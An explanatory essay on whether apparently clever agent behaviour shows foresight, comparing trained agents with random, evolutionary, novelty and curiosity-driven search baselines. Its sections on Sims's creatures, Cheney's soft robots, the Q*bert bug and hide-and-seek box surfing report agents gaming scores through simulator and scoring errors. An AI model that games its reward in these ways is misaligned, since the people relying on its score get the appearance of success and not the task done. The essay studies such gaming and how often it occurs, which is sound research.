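# Random, curiosity-driven and evolutionary baselines for apparently clever agent behaviour

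## Clever-looking behaviour and the searches it can be compared with

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak for the slope, so if it drives straight at the flag, it stalls partway up and rolls back. It can reach the flag by first driving left, away from the flag and up the opposite hill, then building speed on the way down.

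The task goes back to Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis. A current standard version is *Mountain Car* in Gymnasium, a software library of test environments. At every time step, the driver accelerates left, accelerates right, or leaves the engine off. The car starts at rest at a horizontal position between −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag stands at 0.5. Each step subtracts one point from the score, and the attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The engine changes the car's velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. On the way up the right-hand hill, the two balance at a position of about −0.39, barely off the valley floor. A car that arrives there with some speed coasts a little further but stops well short of the flag.

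A trained program that gets the car to the flag may seem to back away *in order to* come back faster, but its success does not show that it looks ahead, because a very short rule produces the same behaviour: push in whichever direction the car is already moving. Pushing with the motion always adds energy, so the swings grow until the car clears the hill. A neural network with two inputs (position and velocity) and three outputs (one per action) needs only six weights to hold this rule, and none of them refers to the flag. The weights from velocity are −1 for "left", 0 for "off" and +1 for "right", the weights from position are all zero, and the program takes the action with the highest output.

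A driver that does work out the consequences of each push would also go left first, so success alone doesn't show whether a driver planned ahead. Researchers face the same problem whenever a trained agent does something that looks clever, such as a detour like this one or a *glitch exploit*, which is behaviour that scores well by using an error in the simulator, the game or the scoring rule. One way to investigate is to run a baseline, which means giving the same task to a search that does no planning and counting how often it arrives at the same behaviour.

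### Agents, policies and foresight

An *agent* is whatever picks the actions, here the driver. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, which is at most 200 steps in Mountain Car. *Reward* is the number the environment returns after each action, here −1 per step. *Training* is any process that adjusts the policy based on earlier episodes, usually to raise the total reward.

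*Foresight* means representing a future consequence of an action and choosing the action because of it, not only because similar actions earned reward before. The six-weight network contains no representation of what will happen, so it cannot choose actions this way.

Learned values are a borderline case. In many reinforcement learning methods, the agent learns a *value* for each state, an estimate of the total reward still to come. A car high on the left-hand hill would get a good value even though the flag is far away. This value is in a sense about the future, but training sets it from the rewards that followed similar states in the past, and it doesn't represent any particular consequence, such as reaching the flag. A value alone doesn't meet the definition used here, though one could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

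### Effective, surprising, foreseen

Observers of clever-looking behaviour tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the behaviour is effective, that it surprised the researcher, and that the agent foresaw its result.

Effectiveness is easy to judge because the score measures it, though a glitch exploit may be effective only at raising the score. Surprise depends on who is watching. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines it as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stresses that it belongs to the experimenter's "subjective experience". The same backward drive in Mountain Car would be obvious to a physicist but might amaze someone who had only ever thought about steering towards goals. The paper also warns about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has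 happened, which makes other people's surprise look sillier than it was.

Whether the agent foresaw the result depends on what goes on inside it, so neither the score nor the researcher's reaction settles the question. An agent can look ahead using a wrong model of the car and never reach the flag. Conversely, the paper counts biological evolution as creative, on the standard definition of creativity as originality plus effectiveness, while saying that it lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. These claims are consistent because the definition concerns only the product.

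### How the searches work

From here on, *undirected search* means any search that does not represent the future consequences of its choices. The kinds below use different information, which considerably affects what one can infer from their successes.

*Random search* draws actions, network weights or outputs from a fixed distribution, without using the results of earlier draws. The simplest version picks a random action at every step. Another version picks a random *policy* and keeps it for whole episodes. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) use this second version in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. For each of three small, fixed network architectures, they draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution, run the resulting policy for 20 episodes and record the scores. They repeat this 10,000 times per architecture.

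Random networks and random actions can behave very differently on the same task. A random network that happens to push with the motion does so throughout the episode, whereas random actions mostly cancel out. Oller and his co-authors also point out that some papers use the name "random search" for procedures that adapt their distribution. Those procedures learn, so they don't belong in this category.

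*Evolutionary search* adds one piece of information, a fitness score for each policy. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, use a deliberately plain version:

1. Start with a population of N networks with random weights.
2. Run each one and record its total reward as its fitness.
3. Keep the top T as parents.
4. Produce N−1 offspring. For each, pick a parent at random and add random noise to all its weights, θ′ = θ + σε, where θ stands for the parent's weights, ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the change.
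5. Copy the best network over unchanged, and go back to step 2.

An evolutionary search scores an agent without identifying which of its actions in an episode were good. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) describes this as judging the agent as a black box, whereas most reinforcement learning tries to assign credit to individual earlier actions. Mutations are also undirected, so only selection guides the search, and selection needs scores that differ. In Mountain Car, every policy that never reaches the flag scores exactly −200, and Oller and colleagues find a large plateau of minimal scores there. Until a mutation happens to produce a policy that reaches the flag, evolution on that plateau drifts because all the policies have the same score.

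Rewarding closeness to the flag would favour cars that push right and stall over cars that back away first. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this kind of problem deceptive. They illustrate it with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when pulled. To get free, a person has to push their fingers further in, which looks like moving away from the goal.

*Novelty search* keeps the evolutionary loop but selects policies for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of their progress toward the goal. The researcher first chooses a way to describe behaviour, for example the place where a robot ends up. The search keeps an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared, and scores each new policy by how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. High-scoring policies become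 parents. The program checks whether a policy has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

In Mountain Car, a novelty search could describe each policy by the furthest points the car reaches on either side. Stalling on the right would soon stop being new, but any policy that swung the car a little wider would count as novel. Its offspring might swing wider still, and if the swings kept widening, the car would reach the flag, even though the search doesn't select for reaching it.

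Lehman and Stanley say the space of behaviours "cannot be explored purposefully", because nobody knows in advance which change to a network will produce something new. But they also say that novelty search isn't a random walk, since its archive of past behaviours discourages returning to them.

A *curiosity bonus* rewards an ordinary learning agent for reaching states that are new to it or that it predicts badly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), one network (the forward model) takes the current state and the chosen action and predicts a compressed description of the next state. The size of the prediction error is the reward. A second network, which learns to guess the action from the states before and after it, shapes the compressed description. As the forward model improves, familiar states stop producing reward, and the agent has to go elsewhere to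 find it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction-error rewards alone in 54 standard environments.

The system contains a forward model, a network that predicts what happens next, but it uses the prediction only after the action, to calculate the reward. The policy doesn't use the forward model to choose actions. It repeats the kinds of action that led to large prediction errors before, which is still learning from past reward, with prediction error as the reward. By the definition above, this is undirected search. An agent that used its forward model to predict the results of possible actions, then chose the one whose result it preferred, would be a different system.

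### Base rates and waiting times

A *base rate* is how often a specified search finds a specified behaviour. The rate means little without its unit, and three units are in use.

A rate *per episode* is the share of single attempts in which the behaviour occurs. A rate *per policy* is the share of policies that show the behaviour reliably enough to meet a chosen threshold. Oller's team average each network's score over 20 episodes. On CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, they find that some networks with fairly low averages still solve the task from a lucky starting position. These networks raise the rate per episode but not the rate per policy.

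A rate *per run* is the share of complete searches that find the behaviour at least once. It doesn't show how many attempts each search made, which can be a very large number. Such and colleagues ran their evolutionary search five times on each of 13 Atari games, with a population of 1,000 and between 348 and 1,834 generations per run, so a single run tried between about 350,000 and 1.8 million policies. A behaviour that appeared in all five runs could still be one that only one random policy in 100,000 shows. Any rate therefore needs to be reported with its *search budget*, which is the number of episodes, policies or samples tried before the behaviour appeared.

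For independent tries the link between the two is simple. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p, and N tries all fail with probability (1−p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1−p)^N

and the mean number of tries up to and including the first success is 1/p. Oller and his co-authors use both expressions to turn the share of successful random networks into an expected search time.

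If each try has a probability of p = 0.001 of producing a behaviour, the mean wait is 1,000 tries. But a search of 1,000 tries finds the behaviour only about 63% of the time, since 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. With 3,000 tries, the chance is about 95%. Half of all searches succeed within 693 tries, well before the mean, because a few very long waits pull the mean up.

The same arithmetic is useful when a search finds nothing. If 3,000 independent tries all fail, the true success rate is probably below one in a thousand, because a rate that high would produce no successes only 5% of the time. The rate could be one in ten thousand or zero, and 3,000 failures are too few to distinguish between them.

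The formula assumes that tries are independent. This is true of random search but not of tries within an evolutionary run, where each generation descends from the last. The 500th generation may easily find what the first had almost no chance of finding. Separate runs from fresh random starts are independent, so for evolutionary and novelty search, N should be the number of runs, which is usually fewer than 100.

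### Three views on who deserves the credit

There are three broad views on what to conclude when a trained agent shows some clever-looking behaviour and somebody has measured how often undirected search finds it.

One view is that variation and selection are enough to produce effective and surprising behaviour, so seeing such behaviour in a trained agent is no reason to add foresight to the explanation. Another is that behaviour undirected search finds easily is poor evidence of foresight, while behaviour it misses on a comparable budget is evidence of something more in the agent. A third is that the search is the wrong place to look, because how a behaviour was found does not show how the finished agent chooses it. Blind evolution could in principle produce a policy that plans, and an elaborate training process could produce something like the six-weight network.

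The disagreement is partly about how strong the evidence from a failed search is. Anyone who uses the baseline as a filter has to say what search budget counts as comparable, and whether the trained agent succeeded through foresight or only because its training made better use of the score. The record of the search is direct evidence about foresight if foresight belongs to the whole process that produced the behaviour, but at best indirect evidence if it belongs to the finished policy at the moment of choice. In the latter case, a better test is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the agent changes its choice before any new reward can teach it to.

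## The view that the search deserves the credit, and the record of digital evolution

The bombardier beetle drives off predators with an explosive chemical spray. People would call an engineer inventive for designing the spray, but it came from mutation and selection, which do not represent future predators. Lehman and colleagues think it would be "parochial" to refuse to call evolution inventive as well.

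This suggests that if a search without foresight can produce clever solutions, cleverness alone does not show that an agent looked ahead.

That conclusion is modest, since one genuine case is enough to establish it and it only blocks an inference. People who hold this view usually want the stronger conclusion that the search *explains* what the trained agent does and leaves nothing for foresight to explain. Their best support is that reinforcement learning closely resembles evolution, since it too tries variations and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

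In one case the two nearly coincide. An *evolution strategy* is an evolutionary search that keeps one central network and moves it towards those of its noisy copies that score well. In a version that OpenAI published in 2017, the i-th copy of the central network θ has weights θ + σεᵢ, the same kind of mutation that Such and colleagues use. The algorithm ranks the λ copies by score and moves θ in the direction

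(1/σλ) Σ rᵢεᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of copy i, so the noise that led to good scores counts most. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, show that if raw scores replace the ranks, this is the same estimate that REINFORCE uses, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. If nobody needs foresight to explain what an evolution strategy produces, it is hard to see why the products of REINFORCE should need it. This doesn't rule out that either algorithm could produce a policy that plans, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever says that one has.

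### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have argued about the same inference in animals since the 1890s. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, had a fox terrier called Tony who could let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to do it under the latch. Over some weeks he spent less and less time at the wrong railings, until he went straight to the right one. Morgan had seen how the trick began, but a visitor who saw only the result would probably have concluded that the dog understood latches.

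In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan argued that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale can explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. For a trained agent, this means preferring habits built up by reward to foresight whenever both fit the behaviour. The canon lets the view move from "foresight isn't necessary" to "don't assume foresight", a step missing from the short argument.

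The main objection is that this step is a preference, not evidence. A lower process isn't more likely to have produced a behaviour just because it could have. The canon protects against crediting an animal with too much, but crediting it with too little is also a mistake. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), argues that researchers should drop the rule and suspend judgement when the evidence favours neither explanation.

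A "lower" explanation, one that doesn't involve planning, is also not always the simpler one. In Mountain Car, the rule "push the way you are moving" is simpler than planning by any reasonable measure. But a chess program that stored a reply for every position instead of looking ahead would need vastly more memory than one that searches a few moves deep.

In the 1903 edition, Morgan added that the canon doesn't rule out explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. With that addition, the canon seems a reasonable starting assumption about trained agents, as long as people look for the independent evidence.

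### How four of the evolved solutions work

*Digital evolution* is evolution inside a computer, where programs or simulated bodies reproduce, vary and compete. Several of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected show how a search without foresight arrived at something that looks like a plan.

In 1994, Karl Sims published a system that evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. Each creature consisted of connected blocks, and a small neural network set the torque at its joints. Sims wanted the creatures to move over land, so he scored them by average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the system produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going.

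Falling scores well because the simulator started every creature upright, and a tall upright body has a lot of potential energy. If the score is the average velocity of the centre of mass, a rigid column of height h that topples moves its centre of mass about h/2 sideways and scores about h/20 per second over ten seconds. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score, without any muscle movement. Evolution can also reach this solution gradually, because a slightly taller column scores slightly more than its parent, whereas a walking gait scores almost nothing until several joints work together. Sims eliminated the towers by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

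Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, had more trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up behind them. They scored nearly ten times the earlier score.

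When Sims evolved swimming, the creatures gained energy from an error in the simulator's arithmetic. A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps of length Δt. His first version used the simple Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant for the whole step. The effect is easiest to see in a mass on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω. Its acceleration is −ω²x, so one step gives

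x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which ought to stay constant. With the new values it becomes

E′ = ½[(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)²]

Multiplying out produces −2ω²xvΔt from the first square and +2ω²xvΔt from the second. These cancel, and what remains is

E′ = ½(v² + ω²x²)(1 + ω²Δt²) = E × [1 + (ωΔt)²]

So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², whatever the mass's position and speed. With a step of 0.01 seconds (an illustrative figure, since the point doesn't depend on Sims's own value), the energy at ω = 2, about one swing every three seconds, grows by 4% per second, which the drag of the water could easily absorb. At ω = 20, about three swings per second, it grows fiftyfold per second.

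The exact factor doesn't carry over to Sims's swimmers, because a creature's joint isn't a free spring. But the dependence on ωΔt explains why some creatures exploited the simulator by twitching small body parts very quickly, which gave them extra energy that pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Such a creature can evolve without needing any representation of numerical integration, because each mutation that speeds up a joint raises the score a little further.

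Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a finer time step for bodies with more cells, so the physics was less accurate for small bodies. Some robots shrank to a few cells, and the step became so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting the collision. The simulator then corrected the overlap with an upward force, and the robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor. A cell moving down at speed u can end a step as much as uΔt below the surface. If the correction works like a spring of stiffness k, it adds up to ½k(uΔt)² of energy, which quadruples when the step doubles.

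This looks more cunning than falling over, because a small body has no obvious advantage apart from its effect on the simulator. A person using the trick on purpose would have to know how the simulator chose its step, but selection only required small bodies to score better. Cheney's team stopped the trick by raising the minimum body size, adding damping at the ground and changing how the simulator calculated the step.

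Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large stock of gaits in simulation beforehand. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts policies into cells by behaviour and keeps the best one in each. They described each gait by the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and the algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination. The team thought that 0% for all six feet was impossible, but MAP-Elites found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. This gait does not exploit any error in the simulated physics.

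The measurements counted only contact by the feet, not the elbows. They also ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over. This robot could walk on its elbows, but the researchers had assumed that with no feet on the ground it would have nothing to walk on. MAP-Elites also keeps a slow gait if it is the best in its cell, so it can build on awkward partial solutions that a search for speed alone would discard.

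### Strange solutions can be common ones

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots that had to drive to a light using two wheels and two light sensors. In a well-known solution from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, each sensor is connected to the wheel on the opposite side, so more light on one side speeds up the far wheel and turns the robot towards the light. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the connection weights to see whether it would arrive at this design.

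Some of the evolved robots backed into the light. Others moved towards it by spinning in off-centre loops that tightened or loosened depending on the light. When the researchers analysed the weights, they found that spinning takes up an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while Braitenberg's solution takes up a relatively tiny part because the robot has to alternate between slight clockwise and anticlockwise turns, which needs a delicate balance.

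If, hypothetically, 10% of random weight settings spin successfully and 0.1% steer in Braitenberg's way, the first success in a random search is a spinner with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%. Evolution probably favours spinners further, since a slightly mutated spinner usually still spins. Spinning won partly because more weight settings produce it, but also because it worked at higher motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often.

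Spinning is a common result of the possible weight settings, but it seems strange to people because a designer starts from the idea of steering. An observer's surprise is therefore a poor guide to how hard a behaviour is to find, which has to be measured by counting the weight settings that produce it.

### What the collection leaves uncounted

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, from the work of more than 50 researchers, in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A story got in only if a run surprised someone, that person remembered it and wrote it up, and the organisers liked it. Nobody recorded how many unsurprising runs the contributors had done, so the 90 submissions might have come from a few thousand runs or many millions.

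The stories tend to give an adverb where a rate would be useful. In the video game NERO, robots "consistently" evolved a wiggle that, because of a bug in the game engine, took them up vertical walls. Krcah's motionless towers appeared "occasionally". Robert Feldt evolved a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, and "almost immediately" got near-perfect scores from forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero. These words suggest that the rates differ a lot, but they are too vague to calculate with.

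The paper still concludes that "surprise in digital evolution is common, rather than a rare exception", but the evidence doesn't show how often surprises occur. Picking the best stories exaggerates how striking a typical run is. But researchers usually fix a bug and move on without publishing it, so the literature probably contains too few such cases. It's hard to say which bias is larger. The organisers suggest surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them.

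The collection is convincing evidence that evolution *can* produce such behaviour. The accounts are first-hand, and one of them is enough for the short argument against inferring foresight. The stronger claim, that search is the likely explanation for a particular trained agent's behaviour, requires studies that report failures as well as successes.

### Three runs of Q*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a very basic evolution strategy, of a kind that dates from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. It starts from one random network with about 1.7 million weights. In each round, it makes 798 noisy copies of the network, runs each copy for one episode, and replaces the network with a weighted average of the best 50. The team trained three times on each game, then tested each final policy on 30 episodes, each starting with up to 30 idle moves to vary the conditions.

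In the game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. The evolution strategy found two odd ways to score. In one, the agent stops trying to complete the level, waits until an enemy is right beside it, and jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies, the agent collects points, and the cycle repeats.

The two published accounts differ on why this works. Lehman and colleagues call it a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent does lose a life, but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one. If they are right, the agent is playing within the rules rather than exploiting a glitch.

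The other behaviour depends on a bug that nobody seems to have known about. After completing the first level, the agent hops from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms blink and the score climbs to almost a million, but the game doesn't advance to the second level. The previous record for a learning program was around 24,000.

The three final policies averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first average is well above a typical game's score, because the policy scored low in 22 of its 30 episodes. The other eight must have averaged close to a million points.

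The base rate is therefore one run in three, and the policy from that run succeeded in about 27% of episodes. The first rate is very uncertain, because one success in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. The search budget was also large, since a run could last thousands of rounds and one thousand rounds took about 800,000 episodes. In three training runs on the same game, OpenAI's evolution strategy never averaged above 12,775.

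The policy used the same weights in every run, including the 22 that scored low, and only the opening moves differed. If the agent had represented the jackpot and chosen its moves to reach it, we would expect it to make up for a slightly different start at least some of the time. It seems more likely that the agent followed a sequence of habits that triggers the bug only when the timing is right. This is not conclusive, because an agent could also foresee the jackpot but lack the skill to reach it.

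### The tunnel in Breakout

Breakout makes a good comparison because observers have credited an agent trained on it with looking ahead. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In 2015, DeepMind published its deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. In Breakout, DQN dug a tunnel through one end of the wall, and the ball then bounced around behind the wall, knocking out bricks. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research blog post on the work, lists the tunnel among DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". In *Nature*, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues more cautiously call it a relatively long-term strategy.

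When DQN plays, its network gives each possible move a learned value, with later points counting for less, and the program takes the move with the highest value. It doesn't simulate the ball's future path. Such estimates fall just outside the definition of foresight used here, but training can use them to develop the tunnelling strategy step by step. A ball behind the wall earns many points quickly, which raises the estimates for the moves just before it gets there. Those higher estimates then raise the ones for earlier moves, until hitting the bricks at the edge also has a high estimate.

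The evolution strategy does not use even these estimates; it adds up each episode's score and keeps the best copies. Yet the best Breakout policy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved also makes a hole at one side of the wall and sends the ball through it, which they note resembles the best strategies from reinforcement learning. So an agent can dig the tunnel without representing the future score or the path of the ball.

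The evolved version was much less dependable. The three policies averaged 106, 80 and 13 points, and the best one had a standard deviation of 158. From some starting positions it lost quickly with only a few points. The *Nature* paper gives DQN an average of about 401. This gap is reasonable evidence that DQN has something the evolved policy lacks, but greater reliability doesn't demonstrate foresight. The difference could also arise because DQN learns from every move, whereas the evolution strategy gets one number per episode.

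Researchers on both sides use language loosely. For example, Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that evolution strategies facilitate "long-term foresight", although their evolution strategy never predicts anything. They seem to mean that a point scored late in the episode counts as much as an early one.

### Avida, and what the rewards contribute

The best counts come from a biology experiment run in Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the energy to run. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution produces a function too complex to appear in one step.

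The function was EQU ("equals"), which takes two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logic instruction, *nand*, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five *nand* operations, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The ancestor of every population had 50 instructions and could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions.

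A program earned extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions earned more. The simplest doubled the program's energy supply, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU, and all but one or two of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
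| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers every way of leaving out one function (8 conditions) or two (28), with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36 conditions, so no single stepping stone was essential. It never evolved without any stepping stones, even though the populations in the last row tried an average of 21.5 million different programs each, against 12.2 million in the first row. That adds up to more than a billion programs without a success. If the true rate were 6% per population, the chance of all 50 populations failing would be less than 5%, so the rate is probably lower.

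These numbers complicate the idea that the search deserves the credit. The same mutation and the same kind of competition produced EQU in almost half the populations or in none, depending on what the researchers rewarded along the way. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck", and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer for biology, but for a trained agent, this dependence on intermediate rewards means that some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the reward. It also means that "evolution could have found this" is plausible mainly when partial versions of the behaviour also score. Partial versions did score for Sims's towers, and the Q*bert bug lay just past the end of a level that earns points even without the bug.

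Avida also produced a useful step backwards, like backing away from the flag in Mountain Car. The researchers traced one successful population mutation by mutation from the ancestor. EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost EQU too, so EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

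Only two programs carried the damaged version, and one of them happened to mutate again before that version died out. Someone who saw only this lineage might say that it gave up a small reward to get a large one. Among the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful in five, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. Harmful mutations are very common in Avida, and almost none lead to anything useful. Researchers notice the few that look like sacrifices because they trace the ancestry of the successful programs.

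### Removing selection and keeping variation

A feature can spread through an evolving population by luck, so its spread doesn't prove that selection favoured it. Researchers in artificial life developed a control for this. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed measuring the rate at which a population absorbs useful genetic innovations. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) then took such measurements in copies of evolving systems without selection. Such a copy is called a *neutral shadow*. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) describes how it works in Echo, a simulated world by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate.

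The shadow runs alongside the real simulation:

1. Whenever an agent in Echo is born, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces. Its child inherits its genotype or, at Echo's own mutation rate, gets a new one.
2. Whenever an agent in Echo dies, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population dies.
3. In both populations, a counter for each genotype goes up by one for every time step that the genotype exists.

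The shadow's births, deaths and mutations match Echo's, but no genotype in the shadow has an advantage. If genotypes last longer in Echo than in the shadow, the likely reason is that they are useful. When the mutation rate was close to 0 or 1, Echo was practically indistinguishable from its shadow. With moderate mutation, frequent interactions and fairly high upkeep for the agents, Echo's genotypes clearly outlasted the shadow's. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics* criticizes how this test corrects for the shadow's activity in artificial systems, and proposes correcting for it separately for each component.

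Echo's shadow can't supply a base rate for clever behaviour because its members have no behaviour. Each is only a genotype with dates of birth, reproduction and death. The shadow shows whether selection kept something, but not how often mutation alone would have produced it.

A version for trained agents would have to run the policies. One could mutate networks for as many generations as in the real search, but choose the parents at random, then let every network attempt the task and count how many show the behaviour. The difference between that count and the count under selection would show how much selection contributed.

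In the Avida populations that earned energy only for EQU, programs that copied themselves faster still had an advantage. Those populations tended to have smaller genomes, whereas in the populations that evolved EQU, the genome had usually grown before EQU appeared. So EQU may have failed to evolve partly because the programs were too short. A control with random parents could separate that effect from the lack of rewards for simpler functions.

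## The view that behaviour which undirected search misses is evidence of something more

A bicycle lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, so if someone opens it at the first attempt, guessing is a poor explanation. People who use undirected search as a filter reason the same way about trained agents. They put random and curiosity-driven agents in the same world and give them a comparable number of attempts. If those agents never show the behaviour, luck is a poor explanation of the trained agent's success, and something else about the agent or its training must explain it.

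Behaviour that undirected search misses does seem to be evidence of something else, but the step from "something else" to foresight is weak. Suppose a lock has three dials of ten digits each, and is so worn that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. Anyone can open it in at most 30 tries, ten per dial, without knowing the combination. Someone who guesses whole combinations at random still needs 1,000 tries on average. The difference shows that the first person had more information, but it came only from the clicks, and using it took no foresight.

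### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers, among randomly generated walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

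An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders get +1 for each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 for each step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the 18-metre-square play area loses 10 points. No part of the reward refers to boxes or ramps.

The agents play against copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. In three training runs, this produced the following sequence.

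| Strategy | Team | Total episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking it | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to get into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Moving the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Box surfing" | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After box surfing |

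To surf, a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. Agents in the simulator can push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, and a grabbed box moves with the agent, so the seeker rides the box to the fort and jumps in. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not surfing.

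The agents also found other glitch exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, describes an early version of the arena without boundaries, where hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever behind it, and always won. The technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's own account, says this happened only "in rare cases". It also lists hiders who used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. Neither account gives a rate.

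The training method Baker and colleagues used does not require intention, although they write that the agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". It makes an action more likely when the reward that follows exceeds the estimate of a second network, the critic, which is not used when the agents play. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.998, so a point scored 144 steps after an action still has about 75% of its weight. Training can therefore reinforce locking a box during the preparation phase, when nobody scores.

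The time surfing took to emerge also looks more like trial and error than planning. The seekers could already climb ramps and move boxes, yet they faced locked ramps for about 270 million episodes before surfing became common. An agent that foresaw what grabbing the box would do should have needed far fewer. Still, it would first have had to learn that an agent on top of a box can move it, an odd fact about the simulator that it could hardly have worked out in advance.

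### What the curious agents did

Baker and colleagues then trained agents in the same environment on curiosity bonuses alone. Most of the agents used *count-based exploration*, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The others used *random network distillation* (RND), which gives larger rewards for unfamiliar observations and works better when observations are complicated. The researchers started agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, so that exploring the rest would earn extra reward.

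The results depended on what counted as a new state:

- When the state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved around and shifted boxes more than in any other version.
- When the state also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, both kinds of movement fell.
- When one to three agents counted everything they could observe, movement fell substantially, especially that of the boxes. RND did slightly better than counting here.

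The first version rewards the agent only for moving a box to a new place, so the researchers had in effect told it that boxes matter. They consider this a severe limitation of the method, since competition produced forts without such a hint. In its post on the study, OpenAI describes the curious agents as moving objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion".

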